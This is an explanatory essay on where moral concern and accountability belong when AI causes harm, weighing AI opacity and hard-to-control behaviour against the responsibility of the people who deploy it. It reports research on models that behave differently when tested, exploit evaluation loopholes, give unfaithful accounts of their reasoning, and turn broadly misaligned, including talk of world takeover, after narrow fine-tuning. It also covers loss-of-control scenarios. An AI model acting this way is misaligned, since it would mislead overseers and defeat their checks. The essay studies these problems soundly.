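# AI opacity and loss of control, or the people behind AI: where moral concern and accountability belong

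## The question, and four things "moral concern" can mean

The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) and accountability is about where moral concern belongs when AI systems cause harm or seem likely to. People who hold the system-first view worry about the systems' opacity, meaning that the people concerned often cannot explain a system's outputs because its owner keeps the workings secret, because they lack the expertise, or because of the nature of the model. They also worry about hard-to-control behaviour, which a system's makers did not intend and could not reliably predict or prevent. People who hold the people-first view focus on the companies and public agencies that build and use these systems, and on the aims and incentives behind them. They suspect that talk of inscrutable machines hides human choices.

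The research is split in a similar way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences and mapped their co-authorships. In their account, safety researchers treat the problem as one of control, and ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one field. But they sorted people by the keywords in their papers, and by that measure about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used both vocabularies, so the fields are less separate than the 83% figure suggests. The fields also don't match the two views exactly. Researchers in both study opacity, under different names, and a safety researcher may well think that the companies are the real problem.

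### A refusal that nobody can explain

Suppose a doctor asks a patient's health insurer to approve back surgery. The insurer runs the request through a model it bought from a software company, and the model returns a low score. An employee who has two minutes for each file signs the refusal. The patient gets a letter with no usable reason. When she calls, the employee cannot tell her why the score was low, and neither can the manager or the engineers at the software company.

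The setting is realistic enough. In a 2024 survey of 93 large American health insurers, 84% used AI for some operational purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. The same survey found 37% using it for prior authorization, the approval that an insurer demands before treatment, as Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, report. They add that predictive models offer little information about what drives a particular approval or denial, and that good evidence on how well the tools work is scarce. (A real dispute, over a tool called nH Predict, comes up later.)

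The way the model was made explains why nobody can say what happened. In an older kind of program, a programmer would have written a rule such as "if the patient has had less than six weeks of physiotherapy, refuse", and anyone with access to the code could point to that line. To make a trained model, developers instead gather many past cases with known outcomes and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs match those outcomes. The finished model consists of those numbers. Nobody wrote a rule about physiotherapy, and if the model has picked up something like one, it may be spread across thousands or millions of values. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as achieving goals without an explicit set of instructions for doing so.

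People still made many decisions around the model. Someone picked the past cases, and someone set the score below which a request fails. These may be different people in different firms. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, here the software company. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the insurer, though one firm can be both.

### The two views at their strongest

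A defender of the system-first view can grant that everyone at the insurer means well, but the patient still gets no reason because nobody has one to give. People who cannot explain an output will also struggle to correct it or to anticipate the next error. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, calls the large-scale version of this "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight.

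More capable systems can also be harder to test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release, even when the testers are honest and careful.

The people-first reply starts with the people who bought the model for the claims department, gave the reviewer two minutes per file, and decided that the letter could go out without a reason. The philosopher Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that the most important moral concern has more to do with the "human actors and agendas behind AI" than with AI being opaque and hard to control. On this account, a system need not be wildly unpredictable. Its makers can, to a degree, learn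 how often it errs, train it further, and restrict its use until the risk is acceptable. The clear threat comes when people deploy it too early, give it authority, or take its output for granted in high-stakes decisions.

That claim about error rates looks right for the insurer's model, because a firm can have doctors re-examine a few hundred refusals and count the mistakes. It is much less certain for the general-purpose systems that Bengio and colleagues describe, since an owner learns little from a measured error rate if the system behaves differently when tested. So the system-first view gets stronger as AI systems become more like the general-purpose ones.

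### Four questions in one

Even so, the two sides often talk past each other, because "the main object of moral concern" can mean at least four things.

"Moral concern" can refer to what we should fear, which depends on where future harm will come from, how likely it is and how bad it would be. We can sensibly fear something that isn't capable of guilt, such as a flood.

Moral concern can also mean whom we should blame, and here the system is a poor candidate. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because the systems cannot choose not to act as they do, and they describe the view that AI systems are not moral agents as the dominant one in philosophy. To be culpable, or deserve blame for a wrong, a person usually needs some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*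 (2018) illustrates the knowledge requirement with John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he threw away the operating booklet unread, because most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant.

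The insurer's employees sort themselves fairly well under these conditions. The reviewer with two minutes per file had little control and little knowledge. The manager did not know that the model made mistakes either, but if she signed the contract without asking how often it did, she is in the position of John with the booklet. Nobody foresaw the refusal of this particular patient. Does that let everyone off? Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be, though many accept that a belief that someone might come to harm is enough, and the usual standard is what a person could reasonably have foreseen. A manager could reasonably foresee that some refusals would be wrong. (Some philosophers think that with learning systems there is sometimes nobody left who meets both conditions, which they call a responsibility gap.)

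A third meaning concerns who must explain and repair harm. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences for it, and an organisation can have that obligation even when no individual in it deserves blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a person's ordinary duty to give others reasons, the duty of public agents to explain themselves before a public forum, culpability, and "active responsibility", the duty to promote certain shared goals and values. Their example of a failure of the first duty is a doctor who cannot explain a machine's diagnosis to a patient, and she may have done nothing blameworthy.

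Liability, which is related to accountability, is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Sometimes it depends on fault. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country, the patient would have to show that the insurer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Other kinds of liability don't require the party who pays to be at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrong, and under strict product liability, a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

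Finally, the phrase can mean the practical question of where intervention works best. American states are already trying to intervene in more than one place. Some rules in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) govern the tool, requiring that it be open to inspection and periodically reviewed for accuracy. Others govern the organisation, such as the bills four states passed in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care on grounds of medical necessity or prior authorization.

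The best place to intervene is not necessarily where the blame lies. Gogoshin's position depends on this distinction, since Gogoshin thinks the people behind AI need attention first but is sceptical of blame. Gogoshin borrows an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller. According to Waller, Toyota once punished individual assembly workers for mistakes, so workers hid them and defective cars left the factory. Quality improved after the company began to treat errors as information about the process.

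So a person can answer "the system" to the first question and "the company" to the second and third without contradiction. David Danks, a philosopher interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, comes close to this. He objects that radiologists who must sign off on AI diagnoses without time to check them become scapegoats, and he wants the companies that create the systems to bear some accountability. He also says that liability alone is not enough, because AI systems increasingly act in surprising ways without direct human prompting. He suggests that some systems may need a form of legal personhood so that they can carry insurance. This proposal is about who pays and does not commit him to thinking that software can deserve blame.

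Some of the disagreement remains. Roytburg and Miller describe a standing complaint that safety research, by focusing on unlikely catastrophes, draws limited money and attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now. Safety researchers complain in turn that calls for justice often give engineers nothing specific to build. Both complaints are about priorities, so they mostly belong to the question of where to intervene, though they also involve some disagreement about what to fear.

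### The replacement test

One way to make the dispute concrete is to take a harmful case and ask whether the harm would remain if only the system were different, and whether it would remain if only the people and their incentives were different. This replacement test is original to this reference and is not an established method.

Suppose the same insurer now has a legible model that is also accurate, meaning that it is right about who is entitled to care. A model trained on the insurer's past decisions could predict them almost perfectly and still be wrong about that. The patient is better off with the accurate model, because it recommends approval and any refusal now comes with a reason that her doctor can dispute. But owners who want fewer approvals can still press reviewers to overrule the model, or write narrower coverage terms, which it will then apply accurately.

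Some evidence suggests that wrongful refusals persist when the decision-making system changes. Mello and colleagues point out that the wish to cut costs predates AI in this field, and that many erroneous denials have come from human reviewers and non-AI algorithms. In one study of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of American public insurance for older people, insurers or appeal bodies reversed nearly 82% of the prior-authorization denials that patients or doctors appealed. That is a lot of reversals, though the figure overstates the general error rate if people mostly appeal their strongest cases, and only a small fraction of denials are appealed.

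In the next case, the insurer has the old model again, but its owners are conscientious. They have doctors check a sample of refusals, discover the errors, and stop using the model to refuse anyone. The model still approves plain cases, and a doctor decides the rest. This is roughly what Mello and colleagues recommend, and our patient probably gets her surgery. But the new owners helped her by changing the model's job. If they had to keep using it as before, with a better-rested reviewer, some wrong refusals would still get through and nobody could explain the scores. So the wrongful refusals in this example depend more on the owners than on the model. But as long as somebody uses the model to refuse care, the model is the reason those refusals can't be explained.

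The test has a serious weakness because the two causes may interact. Suppose a wrongful refusal happens only when the model errs and a hurried reviewer fails to notice. Replacing either one prevents the harm, so each appears wholly responsible, and their shares add up to 200%. Now suppose the model scores the patient too low, but the reviewer also has a quota and would have refused her anyway. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, so neither appears responsible.

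Porter and colleagues avoid this trap by asking only whether something was *a* cause, not whether it was *the* cause. They use a standard from legal theory that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The low score and the reviewer's conduct both meet this standard in each of the cases above. But the standard does not rank causes, and people usually want a ranking when they ask what to worry about first.

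It can also be hard to change either the people or the model while keeping the other the same. If the software company trained the model on the insurer's old denials, the model reflects the former owners' habits, and conscientious new owners inherit them. The model can also influence the people, since making reviews cheap gives an insurer a reason to demand more of them. The same difficulty arises with frontier AI, where *International AI Safety Report* says that competitive pressure between developers may partly determine the risk of losing control of AI systems.

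The test is only about causes. On Porter and colleagues' account, having caused a harm is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility or for legal liability. Even if replacing the insurer's owners would have spared the patient, it is still unclear whether those owners could have known about the errors, and whether they owe her anything if they could not.

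## Opacity: what cannot be understood and what is kept secret

The patient got no reason for the insurer's refusal, and there could be several explanations for that. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) labels intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. They need different remedies, which different people can provide.

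### Three kinds of opacity and who could remove them

Intentional concealment is the simplest kind of opacity. The software company knows what data it trained the model on and how often the model erred in its own tests, but keeps this secret. It could publish the information at any time, or a legislature or court could order it to. Companies usually object that competitors would copy them or that applicants would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both problems can be real. Gaming wastes people's effort and makes scores less informative, and exposing trade secrets may discourage innovation. But they define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that wins someone an outcome they don't deserve. Under that definition, a patient who does six weeks of physiotherapy after learning that the insurer wants it is not gaming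 the system.

The insurer could also disclose different information to different audiences. It could tell patients its criteria, show a regulator the training data, and show competitors neither. It could publish its error rates for different groups of patients without revealing how the model works. Cofone and Strandburg want unequal error rates across groups to trigger a demand for more information, because firms have their own interests and may claim secrecy to hide a bad product. If Cofone and Strandburg are right, the public can often remove much of this opacity with few drawbacks, though the owner may object.

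Technical illiteracy means having the information but being unable to read it. Giving our patient the code wouldn't help her, but giving her an expert might, and that would mostly take the expert's time. The label is a little unfair, though, because even an expert who knows how to read a model may be unable to go through millions of connections. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary human limits can make a system opaque in practice even when it is understandable in principle.

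Cognitive mismatch would remain even if the company published everything and the patient had a doctorate in computer science. The training procedure does not favour combinations of numbers that match ideas people use, such as "has already tried physiotherapy". Developers may not know which parts of the finished program come from their own instructions and which come from the training data.

The training process is also hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that it has three properties that also limit scientists' understanding of complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context. Sensitivity to starting conditions means that a tiny difference at the start can produce a large difference later, as in the weather.

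A developer can avoid the mismatch by choosing a simpler kind of model, which may reduce accuracy. Otherwise researchers have to build tools for reading complex models, which takes years and may not work. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argued that such tools could address both illiteracy and mismatch, whereas secrecy could be hard to solve. That makes sense if a company has good lawyers, but a court can still order the company to disclose its model, and disclosure alone doesn't make a complex model comprehensible.

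Burrell's list may also be incomplete. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds other kinds of opacity, including one that comes from strategic behaviour by the AI system. A model that behaves differently when tested seems to be an example, and publishing its code or hiring an expert might not reveal the difference.

### What people lose when nobody explains

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the decision. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

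In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case to argue that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and challenging mistakes afterwards. A teacher who doesn't know what IMPACT rewards can't do any of these well. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is important enough to support a right to explanation when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. The right must also be necessary to protect the interest and must not impose too great a burden.

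Opacity can also hide discrimination. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles it. Most applicants don't have a relative with legal training to help them. Vredenburgh argues that an ordinary person who learned about the red score still wouldn't know what it was supposed to measure, or whether it measured that well.

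The people in charge also lose the ability to justify what they do. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. If an official can't say why the city fired a teacher, the public has no explanation to challenge.

Vredenburgh borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel between knowing the general rules that connect inputs to outputs, knowing how the code produces those results, and knowing how the program handled one particular case. She argues that people need only the first, plus the reasons for having those rules. Her example is an Australian government program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Knowing that rule is enough to see the flaw, because someone who worked for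 six months and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have had an income all year.

She says computer scientists can explain a complex model by training a simpler one, with explicit rules, to imitate it and then comparing the two on new cases. She considers such explanations inexpensive.

An imitation can agree with the original most of the time and still be wrong about a particular person. If it gives the true grounds for 95% of refusals, one refused patient in twenty gets a false reason and has no way to know. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. Taylor (2023) is more sceptical. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, she argues that the explanations we have moral reasons to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That would probably catch a model that rejects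 disabled applicants too often. It helps an individual much less, because a patient who knows that 8% of refusals are wrong still can't tell whether hers is one of them.

### Are people any easier to understand?

A natural objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. When we ask a judge or a doctor to explain a decision, we want to know what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, not to see a brain scan. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance", and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions need the same sort of explanation rather than a description of the system's inner workings.

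Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, report an argument by the philosopher Alex London that a doctor's overall impression of a patient is often neither transparent nor well documented, and that doctors routinely prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. If a good record makes such treatment acceptable, it could also make an opaque model acceptable. A 2022 British Psychological Society article about research on this question sensibly adds that the argument favours algorithms that are more accurate than people, so somebody has to show that they are.

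Other philosophers defend a double standard, at least in some situations. One of their replies is that an explanation in terms of reasons may not help us fix a malfunction. Suppose the insurer's model reads European dates in the American order, so that physiotherapy that began on 3 April appears to have begun on 4 March. "The model treated the patient as having finished the course" might be a good explanation in terms of reasons, but it would be useless to the engineer fixing the problem, who needs to know about the dates. We also look beyond people's reasons when we suspect that something else is affecting their behaviour, such as a neurological condition.

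These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the patient and the engineer need different things. The patient needs a reason she can dispute, and the human standard may be enough for that, but the engineer needs more. An article on Verfassungsblog argues for keeping the human standard in public administration, partly because the agency then stays fully responsible for its decisions, however it reaches them. Comparisons with a single human decision-maker also tend to miss the difference in scale. A prejudiced reviewer affects the files she handles, while a flawed model can affect every file in the company.

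### Kroll and Rudin: opacity as somebody's decision

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error. He argues that whoever decided to use the system presumably believed it was adequate for some purpose, and we can ask what that belief was based on even if nobody can trace an individual output.

Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. One is to look at its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. It is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advert, but advertising companies routinely measure clicks and profits, and they spend heavily on the systems based on those results. Kroll also imagines a lender whose model has learned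 that well-dressed borrowers tend to be good risks. The correlation may be strong, but a competent review would reject the model because dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy.

He concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand. But he calls it "malpractice" when an organisation applies a model without considering what it captures and the results are bad. He is also wary of explanations that a system generates for its own outputs, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation and people tend to trust answers from machines.

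If Kroll is right, opacity is a poor excuse. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, responsible AI consultant Alexandra Frye makes the related point that companies already know black-box models don't provide reliable explanations of specific decisions. A manager who buys one anyway knows in advance that she won't get those explanations, which makes her much like John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread.

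Cynthia Rudin, also a computer scientist, makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that simple, readable models often predict as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as age or number of convictions. She also objected to explaining a black box after the fact. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original, and any less faithful explanation is wrong in some cases. A firm that uses a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model would do as well therefore ought to defend that choice. Kroll would accept an unreadable model if its owners had validated it properly, whereas Rudin wants them to look for a readable one first.

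### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

In the 2010s a risk score called COMPAS became the usual test case for these arguments. American courts used it to estimate how likely a defendant was to offend again. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting itself. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret.

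In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the information about him used in the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports containing such scores to warn judges about their limits, including the secrecy about how they are calculated. Checking the inputs can help a defendant find errors in them, but it doesn't allow him to argue that the program gives his age too much weight.

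So Loomis's complaint was about concealment. COMPAS may not have needed to be complex. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), compared it with a model that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions. On records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and the two-factor model about 67%. Rudin's even simpler rule predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could apply it to himself in a few seconds.

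The best-known criticism of COMPAS concerned race. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and found, as Kroll recounts, that the tool wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. They didn't need the secret formula to do this. The company has rejected many of the criticisms, and Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, observes that much depends on how one defines fairness.

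The reason is partly mathematical. In two invented groups of 1,000 people each, 60% of people with a high score and 30% of people with a low score are arrested again, so the score means the same thing in both groups. In the first group, 500 people have a high score. Of these, 200 are not arrested again, and neither are 350 of the low scorers, so 200 of the 550 people who are not arrested again (36%) had a high score. In the second group, only 200 people have a high score, and the same calculation gives 80 out of 640, or 12.5%. Although the score is equally reliable in both groups, people who are not arrested again are almost three times as likely to have a high score in the first group as in the second. Kroll explains the COMPAS disparity as a result of different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same thing for everyone.

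Under the replacement test, if we replace only the system, with Rudin's published rule, Loomis gets a reason he can dispute and the court loses little or no accuracy. But the rule would still be wrong about one person in three, and the racial disparity could well persist, because the rule relies on past offences and predicts arrests. If we replace only the people, with a company that publishes its formula or a court that refuses to consider secret scores, his complaint also disappears. Either change is enough, so this is one of the cases where the test can't divide up the blame. Still, people kept the formula secret, and they had little technical excuse when a rule this simple was available.

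The people who use a score also matter. Susienka writes that COMPAS wasn't intended as a stand-alone tool but has often become one in practice. A judge can also defer too much to a readable rule.

### Do the arguments work for large language models?

COMPAS is an easy case for the people-first view because its task was narrow and its inputs were meaningful categories, such as age and criminal record. Rudin's argument doesn't apply directly to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Nobody can write a short list of rules for reading a patient's medical file and drafting a letter about it.

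Medical images raise a similar problem. Lang and colleagues describe a Google model, trained on about 91,000 mammograms, that missed 9.4% fewer cancers and raised 5.7% fewer false alarms than American radiologists. Its developers did not know why it labelled a particular image cancerous. If those figures hold up in practice, a hospital that insists on a less accurate model that it can understand will miss more cancers.

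But even if nothing simple can replace a model, a simple rule may be able to replace it in making the decision. The insurer could use a language model only to find in the patient's file how many weeks of physiotherapy she has had, show her that number, and then apply a published rule. The model would still be opaque, but she could check the number. An insurer that instead asks the model whether to approve the surgery has chosen the more opaque arrangement, and Rudin's demand for a justification applies to that choice.

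Kroll's argument also needs some revision for general-purpose language models. He assumes that people build a system for a specific purpose and can test it against that purpose. A general-purpose model has no such specification, so a deployer who didn't build it has to judge whether it is fit to review surgery requests. Outcomes are also harder to measure, because users can type anything and, as Bengio and colleagues report, some models can distinguish tests from real use. Kroll says that engineers can make any system reproducible. Even if this is true of language models, an auditor who reran the refusal would get the same answer without an explanation for it.

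Recent authors disagree about how much of the opacity is technical. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls it intrinsic to the mathematics of large models and not merely a product of secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg, whose argument explicitly covers language models, think that people often overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as the characteristics of its training data. These claims are compatible, because a company may be able to tell us everything about how it made and tested a model and still not be able to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

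### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability research tries to reduce the mismatch itself by working out what happens inside a trained model. One of the more detailed attempts is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They built a stand-in for it from parts that are easier to interpret and traced which parts influenced which others, one prompt at a time. Then they changed the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

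In one test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", they found activity inside it that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced this with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That is good evidence of an intermediate step, and better than a plausible story about the output. But the researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours of human work, so an insurer couldn't do this for every refusal.

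A model's account of itself can be wrong, so researchers can't rely on asking it how it works, though that would be much easier than examining its computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

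Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in about 39%. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a good deal, but its failure to mention an influence isn't evidence that the influence was absent.

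These 2025 results come from older models, and the exact figures may not hold for later ones, but the general difficulty remains. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, from June 2026, still describes both what neural networks learn and how they learn it as relatively incomprehensible. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar suspects that explanations may never catch up as models grow. He finds this less worrying than it sounds, because a model can be useful even when our explanation of it is incorrect.

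Whether opacity is worrying depends on what we want the explanation for. A perfect tool that showed the patient that the insurer's refusal depended on her postcode would help her greatly, but it wouldn't tell her whether a postcode is a good reason to refuse surgery. The right to explanation, as Vredenburgh describes it, includes the reasons in favor of a rule, and only the insurer can give those. A developer who wants to find out whether a model behaves differently under test needs facts about the inside of the model, which he can't get by being more candid.

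## Behaviour that nobody chose, and what control means

Opacity and poor control can each occur without the other. Suppose the insurer uses a second model to pick the music that callers hear while they wait. Nobody can explain why one caller gets Vivaldi and another gets soft jazz. But the model can only choose from twelve tracks that an employee has approved, so the worst it can do is annoy a caller. The insurer therefore has all the control it needs over this model without understanding how it chooses.

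Suppose the insurer also runs an ordinary program with a single rule, which cancels the policy of anyone whose payment is more than 30 days late. Any employee can read the rule. One night the bank sends a file with the wrong dates, and by morning the program has cancelled 200,000 policies and told the hospitals. Everyone can see what went wrong, but that doesn't help a patient whose operation was due at eight o'clock.

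Control therefore depends on what a system can affect, how fast it acts and whether anyone can step in, as well as on how well people understand it.

### Three degrees of control

The tightest kind of control is having a person decide what to do with each suggestion the system makes. A looser kind is setting limits in advance, as the insurer's conscientious owners did when they let the model approve surgery but not refuse it. The loosest is being able to stop the system once someone notices a problem.

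Choosing each output often happens only on paper, though it sounds like the safest form of control. The reviewer with two minutes per file, for example, formally decides every case. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own within a few months of starting to use AI. So a person whose job is to check the system may gradually lose the skill to do so.

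Limits on an AI system don't require anyone to be alert at the right moment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds that a deployer can set: limits on where and for what purpose people use the system, on what resources it can reach (such as the internet), and on what it may do with those resources. The playbook recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires. It focuses on these factors outside the system because researchers still have a limited understanding of how a system's own capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control.

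Being able to stop a system helps only if someone notices the problem in time and can reach every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back.

"Loss of control" also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues compared twelve scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. Their mildest category, "deviation", causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for advanced systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". By that definition,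 nobody has lost control of a chatbot that insults customers, even though its behaviour is hard to control. Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" for small failures will lead people to stop taking the larger danger seriously.

### What makes control meaningful

A person can have some control over a system but too little to be fairly held responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what more is needed. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments agreed that people should keep control of such weapons, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not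 enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information and too few options to have meaningful control.

They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone fails the first condition, because he sees a good reason to go but his phobia prevents him from acting on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

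Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. To check this, we ask what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example is a model that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The insurer's model could have the same defect if it correctly refuses unnecessary operations only because the hospitals that propose them happen to use a particular billing program.

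The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from the way we trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he was responsible when he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot who can't override an automated system in an emergency may be responsible for not checking it before the flight, or the designers may be responsible for making that check too difficult.

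The same person must meet both parts of this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limitations but think that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they overestimate the weapon because of poor training. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. This could easily happen at the insurer if the software engineers know that the model is unreliable for rare conditions but the manager who accepts responsibility for refusals does not.

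The account allows a system to act without anyone approving each decision. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drives only in lanes without them. The account also doesn't require good aims. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is culpable for the attack. So meaningful human control makes it easier to find the responsible person, but it doesn't make a system safe.

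It is difficult to decide which reasons are "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track, and that people with different values can disagree about whether a given system meets the condition. For a car, traffic law provides much of the answer. It is much harder to say whose reasons a chatbot should track when its maker, its users and the people they talk about want different things.

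### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that departs from what people intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw.

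Although the examples contained nothing about violence or power, when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing. The educational examples also contained flawed code, which suggests that the effect comes from giving bad code to someone who hasn't asked for it, and not from the code alone.

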